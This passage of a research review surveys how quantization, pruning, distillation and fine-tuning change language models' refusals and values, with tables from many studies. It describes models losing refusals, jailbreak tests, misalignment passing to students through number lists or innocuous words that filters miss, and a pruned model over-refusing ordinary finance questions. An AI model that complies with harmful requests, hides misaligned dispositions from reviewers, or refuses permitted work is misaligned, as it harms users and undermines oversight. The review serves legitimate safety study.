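Kaya's models are small, and behaviour in a larger one seems to shift more consistently in one direction. In *Aligned but Fragile*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) disturbed Llama-3-8B by rounding its weights, adding noise to them, or adding noise to its activations, the numbers the network computes as it runs. The table shows the share of harmful requests the model answered, according to three measures. Two use trained classifiers, and the third checks for stock refusal phrases.

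| Disturbance | Perplexity | HarmBench classifier | Llama Guard | No refusal phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3 | 10.7% | 8.3% | 13.3% |
| 4-bit weights | 9.0 | 21.0% | 18.3% | 22.8% |
| Weakest weight noise | 10.4 | 14.7% | 11.0% | 16.3% |
| Strongest weight noise | 20.8 | 16.7% | 22.3% | 28.3% |
| Strongest activation noise | 22.3 | 23.3% | 62.7% | 56.0% |

Every disturbance made the model less safe by every measure. This may be partly because it refused about 90% of the requests to begin with, so it had far more room to get worse than to improve. Kaya's Llama started at 45% compliance and could move either way. Strong noise may also have a common effect that weak noise lacks, because it damages the network's ability to recognize harmful requests.

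The kind of disturbance still made a difference. Rounding to 4 bits roughly doubled the share of harmful answers while raising perplexity by 9%. The weakest noise added to the weights raised perplexity by 26% but increased the share of harmful answers less. Liu and colleagues did not match the sizes of the errors, so this comparison is less controlled than Kaya's.

In Qwen2-7B, even whether the harmful share rose or fell depended on the measure. The strongest weight noise lowered it from 29.7% to 24.9% according to the HarmBench classifier but raised it from 30.7% to 39.0% according to Llama Guard. When Liu and colleagues stored the weights and activations at 4 bits, perplexity rose above 3,000, which means the model could no longer write sensible text. The HarmBench classifier labelled none of the answers harmful, while the search for refusal phrases counted all of them as harmful.

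Liu and colleagues also tried to make refusals sturdier. They gave Llama-3-8B 100 steps of ordinary safety training, then ten steps of a second method. Each of those ten steps measures the training loss after adding a small random change to the weights and again after subtracting it, then moves the weights in the direction that gave the lower loss. By the HarmBench measure, ordinary training cut the 4-bit model's harmful answers from 21.0% to 9.0%, and the second method cut them further to 6.7%. Ten more steps of ordinary training helped less. The second method made no difference against strong weight noise, so most of the protection came from the ordinary safety training.

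## What happens to values when weights are removed?

Quantization changes almost every weight slightly, whereas pruning removes some weights and usually leaves the rest unchanged. Engineers who prune to save memory look for weights that hardly affect how the model handles ordinary text. Researchers also prune as an experiment, removing the weights that seem to support one behaviour and checking what else the model loses, much as neurologists compare patients with different lesions.

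### Choosing which weights to remove

The simplest method, magnitude pruning, removes the weights closest to zero. But a small weight can matter a great deal if it multiplies a large input. A method called Wanda therefore runs some sample text through the model, usually web pages, and scores each weight like this:

score = size of the weight × typical size of its input

It then removes the weights with the lowest scores in each row. Suppose each method must remove two of the four weights from the earlier rounding example, and the last weight receives much larger inputs than the others.

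| Weight | Typical input | Wanda score | Magnitude pruning | Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 1 | 0.70 | keeps | keeps |
| −0.33 | 1 | 0.33 | keeps | removes |
| 0.12 | 1 | 0.12 | removes | removes |
| 0.04 | 10 | 0.40 | removes | keeps |

SparseGPT, a third method, also adjusts the remaining weights to make up for the missing ones, much as GPTQ does when it rounds.

All of these methods can remove weights from anywhere in the network by setting them to zero, but this doesn't shrink a standard file, because a zero takes up as much space as any other number. When Rath and Maliakkal (2026) removed up to 70% of the weights in Mistral-7B's main layers for *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias*, the file stayed at 14.5 gigabytes and the model ran no faster on an Apple computer. Some chips do run faster when two of every four neighbouring weights are zero, an arrangement called the 2:4 pattern.

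Removing whole units, such as layers, makes a model smaller. Attention layers let a network draw on other parts of the text. In *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026), Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues removed up to 16 of these layers from five models that each had 32 or 36, starting with the layers that changed their input least. With up to eight layers gone, accuracy usually fell by less than 6 percentage points, but in the Mistral and Llama models, confidence became a worse guide to whether an answer was right. None of the tests concerned values. Still, if confidence can shift while accuracy mostly holds, a pruned model could also keep giving good answers to moral questions while favoring them over bad answers by a smaller margin.

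### Seventeen compressed models

*UNICOMP* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) is the broadest comparison of compression methods. It tested 17 compressed versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Wanda and SparseGPT each removed half the weights, either from anywhere or in the 2:4 pattern. AWQ and GPTQ stored weights at 4 bits, and SmoothQuant stored both weights and activations at 8 bits. The last three versions were cut-down copies of the originals, trained by distillation. Two were Minitron versions of Llama, one with fewer layers and one with narrower layers, and the third was a Low-Rank Clone of Qwen.

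Von Rad and colleagues used 30 datasets to measure truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy and ethics. They scored each compressed model against its original:

retained score = 100 × average of (compressed model's score / original's score)

A score of 100 means no overall loss, and a higher one means an improvement. The table gives the three measures closest to values.

| Method | Llama: safety | Llama: fairness | Llama: ethics | Qwen: safety | Qwen: fairness | Qwen: ethics |
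|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda, anywhere | 101 | 85 | 89 | 77 | 58 | 98 |
| Wanda, 2:4 | 96 | 94 | 72 | 89 | 75 | 92 |
| SparseGPT, anywhere | 101 | 71 | 96 | 78 | 67 | 100 |
| SparseGPT, 2:4 | 99 | 90 | 82 | 92 | 58 | 95 |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 98 | 68 | 100 | 93 | 103 | 100 |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 84 | 77 | 99 | 87 | 72 | 100 |
| SmoothQuant, 8 bits | 102 | 70 | 96 | 96 | 67 | 100 |
| Minitron, fewer layers | 86 | 69 | 82 | – | – | – |
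| Minitron, narrower layers | 84 | 75 | 86 | – | – | – |
| Low-Rank Clone | – | – | – | 72 | 124 | 95 |

Von Rad and colleagues then compared these scores with general performance, which combined knowledge, reasoning, instruction following, and multilingual and cultural questions. A rank correlation of 1 means that two measures put the 17 models in the same order, and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. The correlation with general performance was 0.90 for ethics but only 0.36 for fairness and −0.04 for safety. They conclude that good general performance is no evidence of safety.

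### A split between knowledge and conduct?

The scores that make up each measure suggest a more mundane explanation for this result, even though it closely resembles E.V.R.'s split between knowledge and conduct. The two look alike because the ethics tests mostly measure a model's opinions and knowledge, while the safety tests measure how it responds to harmful requests.

The ethics measure has three parts. The first tests whether the model can judge if behaviour is wrong, and the second tests how it chooses between actions. The third, "awareness", tests its understanding of its own abilities and of people's emotions and perspectives. Pruning Llama with Wanda in the 2:4 pattern lowered the score for moral judgement only from 63 to 59 and the score for choosing actions from 99 to 80, but it lowered awareness from 81 to 33. About 70% of the loss in "ethics" came from awareness, which has more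 to do with general ability than with morality. Qwen scored 68 on moral judgement before compression and between 66 and 69 in every compressed version.

The safety measure combines tests of whether the model refuses plainly harmful requests, resists jailbreaks, and wrongly refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous. The jailbreak scores are unreliable. The automatic judge agreed with a human on only 8 of the 13 jailbreak answers the researchers checked. Also, 13 of the 19 published jailbreak scores match, to two decimal places, a score in the column for plainly harmful requests, often a different model's. These matches are hard to explain by chance and may come from a copying error.

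Qwen's safety score dropped to 77 under Wanda mainly because its jailbreak score fell from 87 to 35, while its refusals of plainly harmful requests fell only from 91% to 86%. Averaging can hide a loss. Llama's safety score was still 96 under 2:4 Wanda pruning, although its refusals of plainly harmful requests fell from 87% to 60%.

If we recalculate the correlation from the published scores and count only refusals of plainly harmful requests, it is about 0.83 instead of −0.04. That figure is rough too, because the 17 versions come from just two original models. But it suggests that refusal mostly declined along with general ability, so the apparent split between ethics and safety is probably a result of how the tests were built.

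The fairness scores have a similar problem. Low-Rank Clone's fairness score of 124 comes from a task about predicting people's incomes, where its score rose from 22 to 39. Its other fairness scores hardly changed.

The Minitron models are the study's best evidence that a compressed model can keep most of its knowledge while refusing far less. They kept 92% and 95% of the original's score on knowledge tests but refused only 36% of plainly harmful requests, compared with 87% for the original. Their ability to follow instructions also fell by about half, which would have given a tester some warning. It is unclear how much of the loss came from cutting the network down and how much from the training that followed.

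### Pruning and stereotypes

Rath and Maliakkal tested pruned models on the 12,148 questions from their quantization study, all of which have "unknown" as the correct answer. They removed between 10% and 70% of the weights from Gemma 2 9B, Mistral-7B and Phi-3.5-mini, choosing the weights at random, by magnitude or with Wanda.

Removing weights at random destroyed the models' ability to predict text. With 30% of its weights removed, Mistral's perplexity rose from 4.4 to more than 41,000. The randomly pruned models gave the stereotyped answer about a third of the time, as they would by guessing among three options. The pruning method Wanda did far less damage to text prediction, but its effect on how often the models gave the stereotyped answer varied from model to model.

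| Model | Measure | Original | 50% removed by Wanda | 70% removed by Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | Stereotyped answers | 6.5% | 6.5% | 33.2% |
| | Perplexity | 8.9 | 13.1 | 67.7 |
| Mistral-7B | Stereotyped answers | 28.2% | 51.9% | 40.5% |
| | Perplexity | 4.4 | 4.5 | 7.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | Stereotyped answers | 14.9% | 14.4% | 38.1% |
| | Perplexity | 4.4 | 5.7 | 19.4 |

Rath and Maliakkal call this the "Smart Pruning Paradox": the method that best preserves fluent language also increases bias the most, so the harm is easy to miss. When Mistral was pruned by 50%, for example, its perplexity hardly changed, but it chose the stereotype more than half the time, far more often than by guessing. This happened in all five categories of question, from age to religion.

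The other two models fit less well. At 50%, neither gave more stereotyped answers than before pruning, even though their perplexity had risen noticeably. Magnitude pruning at the same level produced more than twice as many stereotyped answers in Phi as Wanda did. Mistral may have been unusually vulnerable because more of its correct answers probably had narrow margins. The original model answered "unknown" to only 60% of the questions, compared with 93% for Gemma and 80% for Phi.

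With 70% of the weights removed, most of the apparent bias could be guessing. Gemma chose the stereotype, "unknown" and the other person almost equally often. Rath and Maliakkal emphasize that, at this level, models gave biased answers to between 48% and 59% of the questions on which they had never given the stereotyped answer. But a question again counted as biased if just one of five answers was stereotyped. A model that guessed afresh each time would meet that standard on 1 − (2/3)⁵, or 87%, of questions, and one that repeated its first guess would meet it on 33%. The reported figures lie between these two.

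They attribute the paradox to Wanda protecting the weights that the model uses for ordinary web text. Few web pages require a writer to withhold judgement about a stranger, so the weights that support this habit may get low scores. There is some evidence that the sample text matters. When von Rad and colleagues replaced the web text with mathematics and science problems, Llama pruned with SparseGPT got 55% on a mathematics test instead of 37%. Neither team tried sample text full of questions that have no good answer, which would test the explanation directly.

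### Rare and common features

In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) found that rarely active features tended to survive pruning better than frequently active ones. They trained sparse autoencoders on three small models before and after pruning, then looked for features in the pruned model that closely matched those in the original. If pruning mainly threatens unusual behaviour, one might expect the rarely active features to disappear first.

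After magnitude pruning removed 30% of the weights in Gemma 3 1B, 76% of the rarest fifth of features survived, compared with 15% of the most common fifth. Llama 3.2 1B showed the same pattern after Wanda pruning removed half its weights, with survival rates of 91% and 23%. Borobia and colleagues suggest that common features share many of their weights with other features, so pruning is more likely to disturb them, whereas a rare feature may depend on a few weights of its own.

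The result may be due more to the autoencoders used to measure it than to the model. Two autoencoders trained from different random seeds shared fewer than 4% of their features, even on the same unpruned model. The comparisons before and after pruning appear to use the same seed, and they found far more matches. A rarely active feature gets little training, so it could match because neither version moved far from where it started.

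A feature's survival after pruning also didn't indicate its importance. Switching off a surviving feature changed the model's output about as much as switching off one that did not survive, with differences of at most 1.2%. Pruning had also ruined some of the models, including Gemma 3, whose perplexity was above 34,000 at 50% Wanda pruning. Nobody checked whether any of the rare features had to do with values, so this is only weak evidence against the explanation from the bias study.

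### Pruning as a lesion experiment

In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) removed weights from Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen 2.5 models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, to find out what the weights do. For each weight, they estimated how much less likely a set of harmful answers would become without it, and separately how much the model's ordinary answers depended on it. They then set to zero the weights that mattered most for harmful answers, except those that ordinary answers also depended on.

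Researchers in one study removed about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion. An automatic judge scored answers to harmful requests from 0, for a refusal or useless reply, to 1, for full and specific help. In one test that got past Llama's refusals, Llama's average score fell from 0.55 to 0.04. In the hardest of the main tests, which used different requests and left the model unable to refuse, the average fell from 0.67 to 0.35, and some of the pruned models' answers were repetitive nonsense. Most general abilities held up well, although instruction following got somewhat worse.

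The same weights supported more than one kind of harmful output. Removing those that supported answers about malware, for example, also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical violence.

Three controls help rule out the possibility that any small lesion would do this. Removing the same number of randomly chosen weights of similar size had almost no effect. Removing the next-highest-ranked weights reduced harmful answers less than removing the top ones. When Orgad and colleagues used the same method on factual knowledge, harmful answers declined roughly in proportion to the models' trivia performance, so the method doesn't isolate every ability.

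#### Recognizing harm without producing it

The pruned models could still recognize harm, though less well than before pruning. Llama still identified essentially all harmful requests, but it labeled 32% of harmless ones harmful, up from 2%. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen identified 90% of harmful requests, down from 99%. On a five-point scale, the quality of their explanations of why a request was harmful fell from 4.6 to 4.2 for Llama and from 5.0 to 3.9 for Qwen.

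These results come from tests that got the models to answer. Otherwise, the pruned models tended to refuse even to discuss the subject. When asked to explain why a request was harmful, Qwen refused 1% of the time before pruning and 99% of the time afterwards.

This caution spread to harmless topics. Llama refused 70% of ordinary personal finance questions, up from 2%. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen usually still answered, but it apologized first in 73% of its replies.

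Training the pruned model further on a few harmful examples restored much of its ability to produce harmful answers, which suggests that pruning had left most of the underlying knowledge in place. However, some of the new answers looked like harmful instructions but contained no useful detail.

These models had mostly lost an ability, which does not show that they had gained better values. The closer parallel to E.V.R. is the reverse experiment, in which Orgad and colleagues removed weights that supported refusal. This also damaged the models' knowledge of harm. Depending on how they chose the weights, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen recognized only 63% or 18% of harmful requests, even though its trivia score fell by no more than 5 percentage points. When asked why a request about pirating software was harmful, one version answered that "pirate software" was an ambiguous phrase. People whose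 vmPFC was damaged in adulthood usually keep much more of their value knowledge than this.

#### The effect of post-training

Post-training seems to make the ability to produce harmful answers easier to separate from the rest of the model. Orgad and colleagues looked for the largest reduction in harmfulness they could get without lowering a model's score on trivia questions by more than 5 percentage points. For Llama 3.1 8B, the largest reduction was 48% before post-training and 92% after.

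OLMo 3 7B has published copies from each stage of training, so the effect of pruning can be compared between stages. With refusal disabled and trivia scores allowed to fall by at most 10 points, pruning reduced harmfulness by 39% in the copy trained on example answers and by 94% in the copy also trained to prefer the better of two answers.

Orgad and colleagues think that post-training concentrates the ability to give harmful answers in fewer weights. But the later copies had also received more training overall, so the comparison cannot prove that safety training was responsible. Moreover, the Qwen models showed strong separation even before their official post-training. They already declined some requests at that stage, so their pretraining text may have included examples of refusal, which could explain the separation. Separation also depends on model size, and the smallest Qwen model tested,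 with 1.5 billion parameters, showed none.

### A few weights or many?

Even when a behaviour depends on very few weights, they can be spread across the network. Orgad and colleagues tested how widely they were spread by repeating the removals within limited stretches of each network. For refusal, removing weights from five to seven neighbouring layers (11% to 16% of the total) was enough to reproduce the full effect. For harmful answers, this took half the layers in Llama, and even half was not enough in the two Qwen models.

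When Orgad and colleagues kept only the few critical weights and set all the others to zero, the model stopped working, so those weights don't contain the whole behaviour. They may work like a fuse, which a circuit needs even though it doesn't produce the electricity. Orgad and colleagues also found a different small set of weights behind emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad advice makes a model misbehave more widely.

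Moral judgement looks more robust than refusal. In the UNICOMP tests, Qwen's moral judgement scores barely changed after half its weights were removed. This suggests that many parts of the network support moral judgement, or that the pruning methods happened to spare the weights it depends on. Nobody has searched in the same way for weights that support honesty or concern for others, so it is too early to extend the findings about harm and refusal to values in general.

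The share of weights removed is a poor measure of how much pruning has damaged a model's values. Removing half of a network's weights can have little effect on one disposition, while removing one in 100,000 can transform another if it depends on those weights.

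## Do values pass from a large model to a smaller one trained to copy it?

A distilled student can pick up its teacher's values only through training. In several experiments, students adopted a teacher's preferences, or its willingness to accept harm, from examples that mentioned neither. Students can also lose values they already had, and many were less likely to refuse harmful requests after distillation.

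### Copying probabilities and copying answers

In the standard method, the teacher and the student read the same text, and each gives a probability to every possible next token. The training software measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are, then adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's. The teacher doesn't change. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

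loss = sum over all tokens of *p* × ln(*p* / *q*)

Here *p* is the teacher's probability for a token and *q* is the student's. The loss is zero when they match for every token.

Suppose a user asks for something harmful, and the reply must begin with one of three words. "Sorry" and "That" (as in "That could hurt someone") lead to a refusal, while "Sure" leads to compliance. The last two columns show how strongly training pushes the student's score for each word up or down.

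| First word | Teacher | Student | Push when copying probabilities | Push when copying the answer "Sorry" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorry | 0.6 | 0.5 | +0.1 | +0.5 |
| That | 0.3 | 0.1 | +0.2 | −0.1 |
| Sure | 0.1 | 0.4 | −0.3 | −0.4 |

The loss here is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.1) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4), or about 0.30. Each push equals the target probability minus the student's current probability.

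A developer can instead have the teacher write a reply and train the student to reproduce it. The target is then 1 for the word the teacher wrote and 0 for all others. In the example, this makes the student less likely to say "That", although the teacher would often have started with that word. With enough written answers the difference would average out, but a single answer carries much less information than the full set of probabilities. Outsiders may have to use this method, because some companies don't reveal their models' probabilities.

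There is also on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and the teacher only supplies probabilities for it.

Training a student to copy a teacher is more like teaching a model than damaging one. The student learns from examples, which may show only a small part of how the teacher would behave. A thousand chemistry answers, for instance, contain no refusals. Training on them can still change the student's values, because developers often start with a small model that has already had post-training, and the new training can disturb the values it has.

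### Harmless lessons can weaken refusals

In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) distilled three chat models into smaller ones from the same families. The smaller models could already refuse harmful requests, and they were trained on harmless everyday instructions. Half of the training loss came from the larger model's probabilities and half from reference answers.

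Some students trained on the instructions in a chat template, which uses special markers to separate a user's message from the model's reply. Others trained on the same text without the markers. All were tested with the markers, as in normal use. The table shows the share of harmful requests they answered on two tests.

| Student | Test | Before | Distilled with template | Distilled without template |
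|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 51.4% | 19.2% |
| | HarmBench | 11.6% | 19.6% | 14.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 30.9% | 27.4% |
| | HarmBench | 12.2% | 39.8% | 29.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| | HarmBench | 17.7% | 30.8% | 17.8% |

Students trained without the template kept most of their refusals, except for Llama on HarmBench, but they also learned less. Gemma's score on ordinary instructions rose from 22.4 to 30.2 with the template and only to 23.6 without it.

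The teacher did not always cause the loss of trained behaviour. When Budathoki and colleagues trained Gemma on the same data with the template but no teacher, it answered 53.2% of the SORRY-Bench requests, slightly more than the distilled student. Qwen's results were also about the same with or without a teacher. In these cases the cause was probably wash-out, in which later, unrelated training removes a trained behaviour. But Llama answered 22.5% of the HarmBench requests after training without a teacher and 39.8% after distillation.

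Budathoki and colleagues think the student's template is the main cause. A model learns to refuse in conversations, so harmless training in the same format may overwrite the habit. Their figures only partly support this. On SORRY-Bench, Gemma answered 18.3% of the requests when only the student had used the template, 16.9% when only the teacher had, and 51.4% when both had. On HarmBench, Llama got much worse when both used it and when neither did, but hardly changed when only one did. Whether the two formats match may therefore matter more than the template itself, perhaps because a student learns less from a teacher that reads the text in a different format.

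### A safe teacher can make students less safe

*Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to improve safety. Models often refuse a harmful request in English but comply with the same request in a less common language. The researchers collected replies from OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 jailbreak prompts in ten languages and trained three smaller models to reproduce those replies. They then tested these models on 3,150 other prompts, some in languages absent from the training data.

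The teacher gave unsafe answers to only 3.1% of the test prompts. The table shows the rates for the students, including a second group that learned only from the teacher's simple refusals.

| Student | Before | Trained on all replies | Trained on simple refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

Llama's rise after training on all the replies could be chance, but repeated runs confirmed the other two.

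Zhang and colleagues suggest three causes. First, about a third of o1-mini's replies were safe but close to harmful material, such as careful handling of an unsafe role-play. A student may learn from these to engage with the subject without learning where the teacher stops. Second, distillation may amplify the teacher's few failures. Third, the students may have forgotten some of what they knew. All three students got worse at school mathematics, with Llama's score falling from 70% to 63%.

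The results for simple refusals are good evidence for the first cause, since removing the other replies made two students safer than they were originally. The filtered dataset was smaller, but less training probably doesn't explain the improvement, because the students' mathematics scores fell about as much as before. The study did not test the second cause separately.

Some of the apparent loss of safety came from Qwen becoming more fluent. Before training, most of its replies in Swahili were unusable. After training, more of its replies were coherent, and more were harmful.

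### Students copy mistakes

Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2026), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, trained more than 4,000 small networks on images, sounds and text to see what student networks learn from the teachers they copy. They compared each student with networks trained independently and with networks trained to copy a "teacher" that gave every option the same probability.

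In many of the image experiments, the real teacher had little measurable influence, and the meaningless one often produced equally accurate students. A better score after distillation therefore does not prove that anything specific to the teacher passed to the student. When the teacher did have a clear influence, distillation raised students' agreement with its errors more than with its correct answers. In a small language model trained on Shakespeare, agreement rose by up to 10 percentage points on the teacher's wrong predictions but only about 2 on its right ones. Larger students copied more of both, and the increase was much steeper for errors.

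This imbalance is partly to be expected. Two independent networks that have learned a task well already agree on most of the correct answers, so copying can add little agreement there, but they have less reason to make the same mistakes. These mistakes were wrong guesses about letters or pictures, not bad values. The same reasoning may still apply to a teacher's unusual dispositions, which a student would be unlikely to develop by itself.

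### Preferences hidden in numbers

A student can even pick up a preference from text that seems unrelated to it, which Cloud and colleagues (2025) called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) repeats the basic experiment. Researchers tell a teacher that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything except numbers and train a student on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student then answers "cat" more often than before. Cloud and colleagues found that misaligned behaviour could pass to a student in the same way, through numbers, computer code or written reasoning.

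There is a mathematical reason to expect this when the teacher and student start from the same weights. Say that acquiring the preference changed the teacher's weights by δ. Its scores for the next number then change by roughly *J*δ, where *J* is again the table of how strongly each score depends on each weight. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference from the teacher's scores, its weights move in the direction *J*ᵀ*J*δ, where *J*ᵀ is *J* with its rows and columns swapped. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is:

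δ · (*J*ᵀ*J*δ) = |*J*δ|²

A square can't be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher overall. It usually moves the student closer, even though the text contains only numbers. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) points out that Cloud and colleagues' theory assumes a single step, but real training takes many.

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that the two models must share their starting weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found exceptions in small Pythia and OLMo models. They counted transfer as successful when a student gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any comparison student did.

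| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median gain in successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training text in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| One Pythia model, one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

Shared weights are therefore not necessary, but number lists usually have only a faint effect without them. In on-policy distillation, teacher-student pairs that shared a model had no consistent advantage over pairs that didn't.

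Even between copies of the same model, the effect can be fragile. Nief and colleagues trained a student on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, using the model's standard opening instructions. The student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers about favourite animals with those instructions, but in 13% without them. The effect also depended on how many extra weights the researchers trained. It disappeared when they trained all of the model's weights, although Tang and colleagues did find it in that case. Nief and colleagues never found the effect in Llama 3.1.

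Abilities can leave similar traces in a model's answers to unrelated prompts. Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions*, gave one copy of a small Qwen model extra training in programming. They then looked for prompts unrelated to programming on which the original model was almost equally likely to choose either of two ordinary words, such as "jacket" and "tie". On these prompts, a slight change in the weights can flip the choice. A second copy of the original, trained on 5,664 one-word answers from the programming-trained copy, solved 51.2% of a set of coding problems. A comparison model trained on the same words matched to the wrong prompts solved 45.9%.

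The student learned nothing useful from a teacher that had memorized the solutions to the coding problems, or from one that had learned a secret code. The method may mostly bring out abilities the student already has. Results for three other models were in the same direction but could have been chance. The study did not examine values.

### Attitudes to harm

The most direct evidence about values comes from Tang and Yen's *Imprinting* (2026). They trained one copy of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to accept harming people in pursuit of a goal, and another to avoid it. Both copies then answered ordinary science and reasoning questions. Tang and Yen kept only the questions that all versions of this teacher model had answered correctly, and trained smaller models on the correct answers.

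The students faced workplace scenarios in which the most effective action carried a stated risk of hurting someone. A Qwen2.5 student avoided the harmful action 59% of the time after learning from the harm-avoiding teacher and 31% after learning from the harm-accepting one. For a student from IBM's Granite family, the figures were 52% and 28%. Neither student started from the same base model as its teacher, so shared starting weights can't explain the difference.

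Part of the signal was in a few words where the two teachers would have chosen differently, often ordinary ones such as "how" or "rather". They made up about 2% of the text, and a reader checking the answers for harmful content would have found nothing to remove. Leaving these words out of training cut the gap between the Granite students from 23 to 10 percentage points, while leaving out the same number of random words did not reduce it.

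The harm-avoiding students were also more reluctant to act when only property was at risk, which looks more like general caution than just better recognition of danger to people. Transfer from a Mistral teacher was weaker, and almost absent in Granite. Refusal tests showed no consistent difference between the students of the two teachers, so a developer who checked only refusals could have missed the change. Later training on safer choices made the students avoid harm more often, but did not remove the influence of the harm-accepting teacher.

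Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, found a similar effect with teachers that had become broadly misaligned after training on narrow sets of bad answers. The students started from the same model as the teacher and saw only harmless prompts, but still picked up some of the misalignment. They picked up more when they learned from the teacher's probabilities than when they copied its written answers. A well-behaved teacher could also restore a misaligned student's behaviour.

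### What a student inherits and what it loses

A student is likely to inherit the behaviour shown in its training examples, along with some of the teacher's errors and dispositions that nobody meant to pass on. The risk is greatest when both began as the same model, but the Granite result shows that it can also occur when the student comes from another family. Developers therefore need to test the teacher's values as well as filter its answers.

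The student will probably stop refusing some requests it used to refuse if the new training examples contain no refusals. Training it on a safer teacher's refusals may help, but Gemma became less safe even when trained only on the simple refusals.

These experiments do not show whether the reasons behind a value also transfer. Zhang, Liu and colleagues suggest that their students copied the form of o1-mini's refusals without learning the principles behind them, but they did not test this. A test could train some students on bare refusals and others on refusals that explain the harm, then give both groups unfamiliar requests that sound dangerous but are harmless, or the reverse. A student that had learned only the teacher's wording would probably get many of these wrong.

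## Can further training wear values away or reverse them?

Distillation is a form of training, and the students that lost their refusals show that new training can overwrite the results of old training. Fine-tuning can do the same to a model's values. Fine-tuning on data unrelated to values may weaken them, an effect called wash-out. Training on one narrow kind of bad conduct may instead make the model behave badly in situations the data didn't cover, which is closer to changing its values than weakening them.

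### Why new lessons disturb old ones

Training adjusts the weights to reduce errors on the current examples, whatever those weights did for earlier ones. In the simplest kind of network, each step works like this:

new weight = old weight − step size × error × input to that weight

Suppose a model's score for refusing is the sum of two weights. One counts whenever a message asks for instructions, and the other counts only if the instructions could hurt someone. Models A and B both give a harmful request a score of 1, but A gets 0.8 of it from the first weight and B gets 0.8 from the second. Someone then trains both on harmless requests for instructions, with a target score of 0. With a step size of 0.5, the first weight halves at every step. The second never changes, because its input is zero for harmless requests.

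| Refusal score for a harmful request | Before | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Model B | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.83 |

A tester who had tried only harmful requests beforehand would have rated the two models equally safe.

In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) proved a similar result for a simple two-layer network. They found the same pattern in small language models, though they measured text prediction rather than values. They post-trained the models on text about music, then fine-tuned them on chemistry. Some of the models had already seen some of the music text during pretraining. Right after post-training, these models predicted music text about as well as the others, but they lost less of that ability during the chemistry training. Feng and colleagues think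 that early exposure lets a network develop features used only for music, which chemistry training doesn't change.

The effect of further training also depends on its subject. In *Mind the Domain Gap*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) taught a small Qwen model mathematics, then briefly trained it further on one of three subjects. A version that had first learned by imitating worked solutions kept 50% of its accuracy after training on mathematics, 78% after computer code and 73% after summaries of news articles. A version that had learned by reinforcement, from its own attempts, kept 50%, 84% and 95%. The mathematics and code examples were deliberately wrong, so some of the loss came from learning mistakes, and the summary training used much larger batches. Still, the advantage of reinforcement depended on the later training. If values behave like this, a model that stays honest after training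 on chemistry might still become less honest when trained to write sales copy.

### Harmless data and lost refusals

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned a Llama model and a Mistral model on two collections of everyday instructions that contained no safety-related questions. They gave the models 440 unsafe requests. For every combination of model and collection, the fine-tuned model fulfilled substantially more of them than the original.

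The researchers tested whether the new content or training itself caused the loss. They kept the questions but replaced the human-written answers with the Llama model's own. Training on these did far less harm, so the content or style of the human-written answers must have caused most of the loss.

The size of the loss also depended on chance. Fraser and colleagues repeated each run with five random seeds, which affect details such as the order of the examples. After four passes through one dataset, the Llama model fulfilled between 73% and 82% of the unsafe requests, depending on the seed. A developer who compares one fine-tuning run with someone else's single run could easily conclude that one method is better when the difference is due to chance.

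### A trained outlook that wore off

Refusal is a narrow habit, but de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) tested something closer to a value in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*. They used two published versions of Qwen3-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, that Li and colleagues had trained to adopt a philosophy of impermanence. A model with this outlook should care less about its own survival and so be less likely to misbehave to protect itself. Li and colleagues trained both versions on answers that Anthropic's Claude had written in the spirit of the philosophy. Before that, they trained one version on synthetic documents about the philosophy's principles, a method called Model-Spec Midtraining.

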